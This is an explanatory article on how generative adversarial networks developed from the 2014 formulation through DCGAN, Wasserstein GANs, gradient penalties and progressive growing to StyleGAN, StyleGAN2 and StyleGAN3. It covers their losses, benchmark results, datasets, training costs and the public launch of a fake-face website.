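# From DCGAN to StyleGAN: how GANs reached photorealistic synthetic faces

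## How GANs work and how their training was made stable, 2014 to 2017

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other so that one learns to produce new images resembling a given collection. That network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, takes images from the collection and the generator and estimates how likely each one is to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the scheme. GANs became the leading way to generate realistic pictures, until diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, overtook them in the early 2020s.

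The progress of GANs is clearest in faces. In 2015 a GAN could produce face crops of 64 by 64 pixels. By 2021 GANs were producing 1024 by 1024 portraits that many people take for photographs, and some were already being used as profile pictures for invented people. Before that, researchers spent several years getting the two networks to train without breaking down.

### The game between the two networks

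The generator $G$ starts from a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers drawn from some simple distribution, and returns an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns a probability $D(x)$ that the image came from the real data. Both networks train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

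Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Training alternates between two steps. The first uses a batch of real images and a batch of latent codes to adjust the discriminator's weights slightly so that the sum goes up. The second uses new codes to adjust the generator's weights so that the sum goes down. The generator never receives real images and learns about them only through the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how each pixel of a generated image would have to change for the discriminator to rate it as more real.

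This causes trouble at the start of training, when the generated images are noise and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Most discriminators compute a raw score and squash it into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to that raw score has size $D$, so the generator receives a signal of only 0.01 from an image with $D = 0.01$. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which is called the non-saturating loss. The slope is then $1-D$, or 0.99 in the same example, and the solution of the game does not change.

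What does the game achieve if all goes well? Hold the generator fixed, and let $p_g$ be the distribution of its images. At each image $x$ the discriminator's payoff is $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$, which is greatest at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

An image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output gets a probability of 3/4. Putting $D^*$ back into the formula gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

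$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the first distribution, of the log of the ratio of the first density to the second. The JSD is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they do not overlap. So the best generator against an optimal discriminator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator can then do no better than output 1/2 for every input.

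The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. Real training meets neither condition, and it tends to fail in one of two ways. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image and ignores the rest of the data. This happens because a generator trained against a fixed discriminator does best by always producing whichever image scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of this, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", if the generator trains too long between updates of the discriminator. In the other failure, vanishing gradients, the discriminator becomes so accurate that its output is flat around every generated image, so the generator gets no indication of how to change.

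### DCGAN

The first remedy was a recipe. Earlier attempts to build larger GANs from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, had mostly failed. After what they describe as extensive exploration, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found a family of designs that trained stably on several datasets. They called it DCGAN, for deep convolutional GAN, and gave five rules for building one:

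- Drop pooling layers, which shrink an image by a fixed rule. Use convolutions with a stride instead, so that the discriminator learns its own way of shrinking and the generator its own way of enlarging.
- Use batch normalisation in both networks. It rescales the input of each unit to mean 0 and variance 1.
- Remove fully connected hidden layers.
- In the generator, use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, in every layer except the last. The last layer uses tanh, which keeps pixel values between −1 and 1.
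- In the discriminator, use the leaky ReLU throughout. It shrinks negative values (here to a fifth) without erasing them.

Batch normalisation mattered most for getting deep generators to start learning, because without it they collapsed every sample to a single point. But it made training oscillate when used in the generator's output layer and the discriminator's input layer, so it had to be left out of both.

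The generator starts with 100 random numbers. A matrix multiplication turns them into a 4 by 4 grid with many channels, and four convolutions then each double the grid's sides, to 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels. Training was about as sensitive to its settings as to the architecture. Radford and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that averages over past gradients, but found its usual learning rate of 0.001 too high and lowered it to 0.0002. They also cut its momentum term $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to 0.5 because the higher value caused oscillation.

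DCGAN's face dataset came from web image searches for the names of people born in the modern era, as listed in the database DBpedia. The searches returned 3 million pictures of 10,000 people, from which a face detector extracted about 350,000 usable crops.

The DCGAN paper's stated aim was to learn reusable features from unlabelled images, not to produce realistic portraits. In the main test, a DCGAN was trained on ImageNet photographs, and a simple linear classifier then used its discriminator's internal features to classify CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. This reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best method based on K-means clustering and 84.3% for a rival neural network.

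Researchers had recently found that arithmetic works on numerical representations of words: "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" lands near "Queen". Radford and colleagues found similar structure in the latent codes of their generated faces. Subtracting the code for one visual concept from another and adding a third gave a new face with the expected combination of traits. The results were unstable with single codes, but averaging the codes of three example faces for each concept made them consistent. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced only noisy overlaps. The team also averaged the codes of faces looking left and of faces looking right, and could turn other faces by shifting their codes along the line between the two averages. These results were early evidence that a generator does more than store pictures, and later face-editing tools developed from this work.

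DCGANs could still go wrong. When training ran on for longer, some filters would collapse into a single oscillating mode.

### The Wasserstein GAN

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gave the first good account of why GAN training was so fragile, starting from a simple experiment. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked remarkably good.

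Under the original GAN loss, the generator learns less as the discriminator improves, because of the geometry of images. A 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, but a DCGAN generator has only 100 inputs, so its images can fill at most a 100-dimensional surface in a 12,288-dimensional space. Real photographs probably also lie on a low-dimensional surface in that space. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any appreciable area, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its slope is zero almost everywhere on both. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the actual discriminator lies within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ bounds how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights. The non-saturating loss avoids vanishing gradients, but its updates become very unstable as the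 discriminator improves.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence causes this problem because it stays at its maximum for any two surfaces of this kind, however close they are. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed replacing it with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is thought of as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work, counted as mass times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other.

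*Wasserstein GAN* illustrates the difference with two parallel lines. Let the real data be spread evenly along a vertical line segment of length 1 at horizontal position 0, and the generated data along the same segment at position $\theta$. All the probability mass must move sideways by $|\theta|$, so the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves differently. If $\theta$ is anything but zero, the segments share no points. On each segment, the density is twice that of the mixture $M$, so both KL terms equal $\log 2$, and so does their average, the divergence. (The paper's printed definition adds the terms without halving them, which would give $2\log 2$, but the value it states is $\log 2$.) The divergence is therefore the same at $\theta = 5$ as at $\theta = 0.001$ and drops to zero only at $\theta = 0$. Its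 gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent cannot use it to move the generated data toward the real data.

Nobody can search through all the ways of moving the earth between two distributions of images. A classical theorem, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, gives an equivalent form:

$$W(P_r, P_\theta) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\theta}[f(x)]$$

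The supremum is taken over all 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning functions whose output never changes by more than the distance between the inputs. For the two segments with $\theta > 0$, the function "minus the horizontal position" attains the supremum. It averages 0 on the real data and $-\theta$ on the generated data, a gap of $\theta$. In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), $f$ is a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues called it a critic because it returns an unbounded score instead of a probability.

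Each round of training updates the critic five times and then the generator once. Each critic update uses 64 real images and 64 images generated from latent codes, and adjusts the critic to widen the gap between its average scores for the two sets. Every critic weight is then clipped to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. The generator update uses fresh latent codes and adjusts the generator to raise the average score of its images. The learning rate is 0.00005, and the optimiser is RMSProp because the critic sometimes became unstable with Adam's momentum.

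Clipping is meant to keep the critic from becoming too steep. Arjovsky and colleagues called it "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide clipping range makes the critic slow to reach its optimum, while a narrow one can make gradients vanish again in deep networks. The researchers kept clipping because it was simple and worked well enough.

The method largely worked. "Wasserstein GAN" reports no mode collapse in any of its experiments, and the method still produced images with generators that broke ordinary GAN training, such as one without batch normalisation. The critic's loss also fell as the pictures improved, which gave researchers a measure of progress that GANs had lacked. All of these experiments used 64-pixel pictures of bedrooms, not faces.

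### Gradient penalties

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, took up the problem of clipping. They found that it drives most weights to the two ends of the permitted range and leaves the critic with overly simple functions. In a 12-layer network, the gradients either exploded or died away from layer to layer, depending on the clipping value. Their replacement, WGAN-GP, adds a gradient penalty, a training term that controls the critic's slope directly:

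$$L = \mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = 10$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $\tilde x$ is a generated one, and $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between them. The penalty uses these points because, in theory, an ideal critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that connect matched real and generated images. Because the penalty applies to each image separately, the critic cannot use batch normalisation, which makes the output for each image depend on the others in the batch.

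WGAN-GP made training more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random variations on the DCGAN architecture and trained each with the standard loss and with WGAN-GP, on 32-pixel ImageNet pictures. They counted a run as a success if it passed a threshold on the Inception Score, an older measure (higher is better) that rewards images which a classifier labels confidently and which cover many classes. At a threshold of 5, only WGAN-GP succeeded on 147 architectures, both methods on 42, neither on 11, and only the standard loss on none. They acknowledge that they chose the set of architectures to show their method in a good light. On equal architectures the images were about as good as those of the standard loss, and training took longer than for a DCGAN. The main benefit of the penalty was that it allowed much deeper networks, up to 101 layers.

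In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) attribute the success of WGAN-GP to the limit on the critic's slope and to well-chosen settings, rather than to the Wasserstein distance. They found that the critic's loss is a poor estimate of the distance, and that methods estimating it better on each batch produce worse images. Even a perfect generator, one that returns real images from the dataset, scores worse on the batch distance than a set of blurry cluster averages, because the distance compares images pixel by pixel.

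If limiting the slope is what stabilizes training, the choice of limit matters, and a slope of 1 causes a problem. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a minimal GAN called the Dirac-GAN, in which all the real data equal 0. The generator has a single parameter $\theta$ and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator is a straight line, $D(x) = \psi x$. Training should end at $\theta = \psi = 0$.

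The generator doesn't settle at $\theta = 0$. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1. The discriminator tilts so that its output is higher to the left, and the generator moves left. The tilt keeps growing and is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to tilt back the other way, and the process repeats in mirror image. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so the pair circles the solution forever. If both networks take finite steps at the same time, they spiral outwards.

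WGAN-GP does not cure this. Once the generator is perfect, the discriminator should be flat, so as to leave it in peace, but the penalty pulls the slope towards 1 and so pushes the generator off again. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeats this objection in its case for the alternative. Mescheder and colleagues showed that neither WGAN nor WGAN-GP settles down on the Dirac-GAN when the critic takes a fixed number of steps per round, as it does in practice. Their own remedy, the R1 penalty, pulls the slope to zero, and only on real images:

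$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty acts like friction. The quantity $\theta^2+\psi^2$ falls at a rate of $2\gamma\psi^2$, so training spirals inward instead of circling. For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with R1 converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can match the data exactly. These conditions make the result much weaker than a guarantee, and the practical evidence is more persuasive. On 1024-pixel celebrity faces, training without a penalty soon ended in mode collapse, while training with R1 remained stable. However, WGAN-GP had also worked on large face images in 2017, when it was used with progressive growing, and Mescheder and colleagues did not explain why.

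### How much the loss matters

To compare all these methods one needs a measure of image quality, and since 2017 that has usually been the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One feeds the real images and, typically, 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the activations of a late layer. Each set of activations has a mean ($m$ for generated images, $m_w$ for real ones) and a covariance matrix ($C$ and $C_w$). Treating both sets as Gaussian, the FID is

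$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

and lower is better. In one dimension this is just the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. With means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2, it comes to 1 + 1 = 2. The measure therefore punishes both unrealistic images and missing variety. When Heusel and colleagues damaged face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and the like, the FID rose steadily with the damage, which the Inception Score did not always do. It has a blind spot, however: a generator that merely stored the training images would score perfectly.

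Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, used it to test seven GAN losses on equal terms. Apart from one loss that needs a special discriminator, every method got the same architecture, and each got 100 random choices of settings per dataset. They then retrained the best version of each 50 times. The mean FIDs of four of the losses were as follows:

| Loss | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
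|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no loss consistently beat the non-saturating loss from 2014, and that computing budget and tuning may explain more of the reported progress than new algorithms. A "bad" method with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget.

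The results in their table are less even than that verdict suggests. WGAN with clipping has the lowest or second-lowest figure in every column, although its lead over the non-saturating loss on digits is well within the noise. On faces, the choice of loss made a large difference, at least with this one network, and WGAN-GP nearly halved the FID of the non-saturating loss. On digits, however, WGAN-GP did far worse than any other loss shown.

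But tuning could matter as much. Heusel and colleagues lowered the best FID of a DCGAN on CelebA from 21.4 to 12.5 by giving the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates, without changing the loss. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, which come from a different network and a smaller sample of images. Lucic and colleagues also cautioned that they had tested only one modest architecture, and that higher-resolution data might require much larger networks, on which the gaps between the losses could widen.

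## From progressive growing to StyleGAN3, 2017 to 2021

GANs are harder to train at high resolution. A large picture contains fine detail that the generator gets wrong, so the discriminator soon learns to tell real images from generated ones, and its gradient then carries little useful information. Large pictures also take up more memory, which forces smaller batches and makes training even less stable. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) overcame these problems in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* and produced varied faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. They worked at NVIDIA, and mostly the same group later built all three versions of StyleGAN.

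### Progressive growing

Progressive growing starts training the generator and discriminator on images of 4 by 4 pixels and keeps them at that resolution until the discriminator has processed 800,000 real images. Each network then gains a block of layers that doubles the resolution. The new block fades in over the next 800,000 images, and both networks train at the new size for another 800,000. The cycle repeats until the images reach 1024 by 1024.

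During a fade-in, the output is $(1-\alpha)$ times the enlarged picture from the old layers plus $\alpha$ times the picture from the new ones, with $\alpha$ rising steadily from 0 to 1. The real images go through the same blend of two resolutions. This protects the trained layers from an abrupt change, and they continue to learn throughout. The networks learn where the head goes before they learn skin texture.

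Growing also saves time because much of the training runs on small, fast networks. At full resolution, a run with growing processed 6.4 million images in 96 hours. Karras and colleagues extrapolated that the same run without growing would take about 520 hours, or 5.4 times as long. Across resolutions, they reported speed-ups of 2 to 6 times.

"Progressive Growing of GANs" tested whether its changes improved image quality by adding them one by one to a WGAN-GP set-up trained on 128-pixel CelebA faces. It measured the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares small patches of real and generated pictures at several levels of detail (lower is better). Progressive growing cut the average distance, in thousandths, from 9.28 to 4.28. The benefit was greatest in fine detail, with the distance falling from 12.99 to 4.62 at the finest level and from 8.73 to 6.06 at the coarsest. The test exaggerates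 the differences because it used a deliberately weak network and stopped training early.

Progressive growing was not enough by itself to reach 1024 pixels. In the next row of the same experiment, shrinking the batch from 64 images to 16, as high resolution requires, raised the distance to 46.23. New settings and the removal of the usual normalisation layers brought it back down to 8.07, and three smaller changes then lowered it to 3.56.

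One of those smaller changes, minibatch standard deviation, helps prevent mode collapse. A late layer of the discriminator computes how much each feature varies across the images in the batch, averages these deviations into a single number, and adds it as an extra feature map. If the generator produces near-copies of one face, this number is lower than it would be for real photos, and the discriminator can use the difference to reject the batch.

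The usual datasets had a maximum resolution of 480 pixels, so Karras and colleagues had to make their own training pictures from CelebA's 202,599 celebrity photographs, some as small as 43 by 55 pixels. They used one neural network to remove compression artefacts and another to enlarge the pictures fourfold. They then cropped the pictures and kept the 30,000 that scored highest on an automatic quality measure, calling this dataset CelebA-HQ. The enlarging network was itself trained adversarially, so some of the fine detail in CelebA-HQ faces is probably synthetic.

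The crop is centred a tenth of the way from the midpoint of the eyes to the midpoint of the mouth. Each side is 4 times the distance between the eyes or 3.6 times the distance from eyes to mouth, whichever is larger. The midpoint of the eyes therefore always falls within about 28 pixels of the centre of a 1024-pixel picture.

### FFHQ

The next project came with NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, a dataset of 70,000 faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They vary far more in age, ethnicity, background and accessories than the earlier celebrity photos. The software library dlib marked 68 landmarks on each face, and a script used them to rotate the picture until the face was level and crop it around the centre. Automatic filters and paid online workers then removed bad pictures, including statues and paintings.

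NVIDIA collected only photographs with permissive licences, but a photographer can grant such a licence without the consent of the person pictured. Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, traced the faces to 67,646 photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts and objected that nobody had explicitly agreed to this use. By August 2023, Flickr users had deleted or hidden 7,734 of the photographs, but the copies remained in the dataset. NVIDIA offers a removal procedure, but it cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

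### StyleGAN

A traditional generator receives the latent code only at its first layer. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) fed it into every layer, borrowing a technique from software that repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork.

An eight-layer mapping network first turns the latent code $z$, here 512 random numbers, into another 512 numbers, $w$. The codes $z$ come from a fixed distribution, and every one of them has to yield a plausible face. If the training data contain no long-haired men, the relationship between $z$ and facial features has to bend to avoid that combination, which entangles hair length with masculinity. The codes $w$ need not follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

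Measurements support this account. Karras and colleagues tested how cleanly a flat boundary in the latent space separates faces by each of 40 attributes, such as sex. The score, where lower is better, fell from 10.78 for $z$ in a traditional generator to 3.79 for $w$ in StyleGAN. Perceptual path length, which measures how abruptly the image changes as one latent code is gradually turned into another, fell from 412 to 234.

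The network that draws the picture starts from a 4 by 4 grid with 512 channels. Training sets the numbers in this grid, and they are the same for every face. All differences between faces enter later, mostly through adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which follows each convolution:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one feature map, the grid of activations in one channel, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. The scale $y_{s,i}$ and the bias $y_{b,i}$ make up the "style", which each layer computes from $w$. For example, an activation of 8 in a map with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 lies 2 standard deviations above the mean. A style with scale 1.5 and bias −1 changes it to 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. Because the normalisation removes the map's previous scale, each style controls only one convolution before the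 next style replaces it.

A style changes a whole feature map at once, which works for pose or lighting but not for the position of individual hairs. To vary such details, StyleGAN adds an image of random noise after every convolution, with a learned strength for each feature map. A traditional generator has to produce this randomness from its activations, which wastes capacity and often leaves visible repeating patterns. In StyleGAN, changing the noise while keeping $w$ fixed moves individual hairs but leaves the person and pose the same.

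Because each style affects only some aspects of the image, StyleGAN can combine two codes in one face, which is called style mixing. Styles at resolutions of 4 to 8 pixels control pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. Those at 16 to 32 pixels control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and those from 64 pixels up mainly affect colour and fine texture. To make such mixtures work, 90% of the generated training images used two codes with a random switching point. When two codes were mixed at test time, the network trained this way had an FID of 5.11, compared with 8.22 for one trained without mixing.

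Truncation trades variety for quality. Rare kinds of face are poorly represented in the training data and tend to come out badly, so one pulls each code towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad \psi < 1$$

At $\psi = 0$, every latent code gives the same average face. Karras and colleagues applied truncation with $\psi = 0.7$ to only the coarse layers for the sample images in their paper, but computed their FID scores without truncation. The published samples were therefore somewhat cleaner and less varied than the images used to compute the scores.

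### Where StyleGAN's gains came from

The FID fell a long way between progressive growing and StyleGAN, but most of the fall had nothing to do with styles. Each row below adds a change to the row above it:

| Change | FFHQ | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive growing baseline | 8.04 | 7.79 |
| Tuning (on FFHQ, also a new loss) | 5.25 | 6.11 |
| Mapping network and AdaIN | 4.85 | 5.34 |
| Learned constant as input | 4.88 | 5.07 |
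| Noise inputs | 4.42 | 5.06 |
| Style mixing in training | 4.40 | 5.17 |

On FFHQ, about three quarters of the improvement came in the tuning step. This step replaced crude resizing inside the networks with smoother filters, swapped WGAN-GP for the non-saturating loss with the R1 penalty, and extended training from 12 to 25 million images because the FID kept falling for longer with R1. On CelebA-HQ, the loss function stayed the same, and tuning still accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain. This fits what Lucic and colleagues had found about how much tuning matters.

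AdaIN contributed little even to the remaining quarter of the improvement. A traditional generator with a mapping network in front of it scored 4.87 on FFHQ, almost the same as the 4.85 with styles added. Most of the rest of the improvement came from noise. The scores only partly support Karras and colleagues' conclusion that the traditional generator was "in every way inferior". The clearer benefit of styles was control over the picture. R3GAN (2025) did not use them.

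### StyleGAN2

People who looked closely at StyleGAN's pictures noticed small blobs like water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found the blobs in the generator's internal feature maps at resolutions of 64 by 64 pixels and above, even when the finished picture looked clean. In perhaps one picture in a thousand, the blob was missing and the face was badly corrupted.

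Karras and colleagues traced the blobs to AdaIN, which normalises every feature map separately and so destroys information about how strong the maps are relative to one another. The generator can get around this by producing a spike in one spot. If a 64 by 64 map has a standard deviation of 1, raising one of its 4,096 values by 640 increases the standard deviation of the whole map to about 10, so normalisation shrinks everything else tenfold. By varying the height of the spike, the generator can control the strength of the rest of the map. They offered this explanation as a hypothesis, but the blobs disappeared when they removed the normalisation.

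Removing it outright would have spoiled style mixing, because a style can amplify some maps by a factor of ten or more. Their replacement, weight demodulation, adjusts the convolution's weights instead of its output:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $w$ is the weights, not the latent code, $s_i$ is the style's scale for input map $i$, $j$ numbers the output maps, $k$ runs over positions in the filter, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take two input maps with weights of 1 and style scales of 3 and 4. The scaled weights are 3 and 4, the root of their summed squares is 5, and the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If the inputs are independent and have unit standard deviation, the output also has unit standard deviation. The method relies on this assumption instead of measuring the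 actual map, so a spike in the map no longer affects the scaling.

The repair barely changed the FID, which moved from 4.40 to 4.39. Two generators of cat pictures also had the same FID, 8.53, even though one produced cat-shaped objects more often. Karras and colleagues suspected that the network used to compute the FID responds to texture more than to shape. Perceptual path length was 387 for the generator that made better cats and 924 for the other, where lower is better.

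That suggested training for smoothness directly. Path length regularisation adds this term to the generator's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,y}\big(\|J_w^T y\|_2 - a\big)^2$$

The matrix $J_w$ describes how much each pixel changes with each number in the latent code $w$, $y$ is an image of random noise, and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\|J_w^T y\|_2$. The penalty is small when a step of a given size in $w$ changes the picture by about the same amount, wherever the step starts and whichever direction it takes. On FFHQ, the penalty cut the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 and barely changed the FID. On car pictures, which vary more, the FID got worse, from 2.83 to 3.43. The smoother generator was also easier to run backwards. Given a picture made by StyleGAN2, one could usually recover a latent code that reproduced it almost perfectly, and so attribute the picture to that network.

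StyleGAN2 next removed progressive growing. In videos of a turning head, the teeth stayed aligned with the camera instead of following the face, and Karras and colleagues blamed the growth schedule. Each resolution serves for a while as the final output and so has to produce the sharpest detail it can, which leaves the middle layers with too much fine detail tied to particular positions. They instead trained at full resolution from the start and used shortcut connections in both networks. In the generator, each resolution produces a colour image, and the output is the sum of these images. Even without a growth schedule, the generator still focused on coarse structure first and fine detail later. This change lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.31, the largest single gain in StyleGAN2.

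Measuring each resolution's contribution to the summed pictures also showed that the 1024-pixel layers added little, and the faces were closer to sharpened 512-pixel images. Doubling the number of feature maps in the higher-resolution layers helped, and the final FID was 2.84. The old StyleGAN with similarly enlarged networks reached only 3.98, so size alone does not explain the result.

These models needed tens of thousands of training photographs. With fewer, the discriminator starts to memorise them. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) countered this with adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), which randomly alters the images shown to the discriminator, and does so more strongly the more it overfits. With ADA, a few thousand images were enough for good results, often a tenth of what StyleGAN2 had needed for the same quality.

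### StyleGAN3

StyleGAN2's faces looked realistic in still images but not in motion. When a head moved, hair and skin texture tended to stay at the same pixels instead of moving with it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, called this texture sticking. They showed it by averaging many pictures generated from nearly identical latent codes. If all details moved together, the average would be evenly blurred, but with StyleGAN2 some of the fur on an animal's face stayed sharp.

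Detail can stick to pixel positions only if the generator can locate them. It gets positional information from image borders, the noise inputs and, most subtly, aliasing. A grid of samples can represent only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, and anything finer reappears as a false, coarser pattern whose position depends on the grid. Simple methods of enlarging a feature map leave traces of the old grid, and functions such as ReLU create sharp corners that contain frequencies too high for the grid to represent. Training amplifies even faint traces until the generator can use them to locate pixels.

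StyleGAN3 treats each feature map as a continuous signal sampled on a grid. At every nonlinear function, the generator doubles the map's resolution, applies the function, filters out frequencies too high for the original grid to represent, and shrinks the map again. It also enlarges maps with much stronger filters than StyleGAN2 used. It removes the noise inputs, adds a margin around the image to hide the borders, and replaces the learned constant input with a set of smooth waves that can shift by any fraction of a pixel.

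Better filters at first made the pictures worse. On 256-pixel faces, the improved borders, enlargement and nonlinear functions together raised the FID from 5.21 to 6.35. The FID fell to 4.78 only when Karras and colleagues also removed more of the high frequencies in all but the last layers, where they are needed.

The group released two versions. StyleGAN3-T handles shifts, while StyleGAN3-R also handles rotation, for which it uses filters that look the same from every angle. The test shifts or rotates the generator's input and checks whether the output moves in the same way, with the match expressed in decibels (higher is better). The results on FFHQ at 1024 pixels were:

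| Generator | FID | Shift score (dB) | Rotation score (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (with wave inputs) | 2.70 | 13.58 | 10.22 |
| StyleGAN3-T | 2.79 | 61.21 | 13.82 |
| StyleGAN3-R | 3.07 | 64.76 | 46.62 |

Converted from decibels, StyleGAN2's typical error under a shift was about 21% of the full range of pixel values, and StyleGAN3-T's was under 0.1%. On aligned faces, the new generators had no better FID than StyleGAN2, and StyleGAN3-R's was slightly worse. On an unaligned version of FFHQ, both were slightly better, at 3.67 and 3.66 against StyleGAN2's 3.79. The change was in movement, which FID does not measure. As in earlier models, the teeth did not turn properly with the head. Karras and colleagues suspected the discriminator, which they had not changed. It may have come to favour front teeth at certain pixels.

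### The cost of training

All four projects trained their 1024-pixel face models on NVIDIA V100 processors, so their processor times are roughly comparable. The first three processor times are the reported training days multiplied by eight, the number of processors used.

| Model | Processor-hours for one model | Electricity for one model | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive growing | about 770 | not reported | not reported |
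| StyleGAN | about 1,340 | not reported | not reported |
| StyleGAN2 | about 1,730 | 0.68 MWh | 51 processor-years, 132 MWh |
| StyleGAN3-T | 1,576 | not reported | 92 processor-years, 225 MWh |
| StyleGAN3-R | 2,248 | 0.87 MWh | (same project) |

The computation needed to train one model therefore roughly tripled in four years. It depended on software as well as design. When the group retrained StyleGAN2 for comparison in 2021, training took only 1,106 processor-hours, probably because newer code did part of the arithmetic at lower precision. Training the finished model used only about 0.5% of the StyleGAN2 project's electricity, and most of the rest went on trying out ideas and settings.

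## Fake faces in public use, 2019 to 2026

StyleGAN's faces reached the public through thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that Phillip Wang, a 33-year-old software engineer, posted on 11 February 2019. It showed a new invented face each time a visitor refreshed the page. The site ran NVIDIA's released face model, so Wang didn't have to train one. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist*, Wang wrote of personally paying for the site to "raise some public awareness for this technology". According to Inverse's *'This Person Does Not Exist' Has Spawned a Host of A.I.-Powered Copycats*, the site had more than 4 million visits in about a week.

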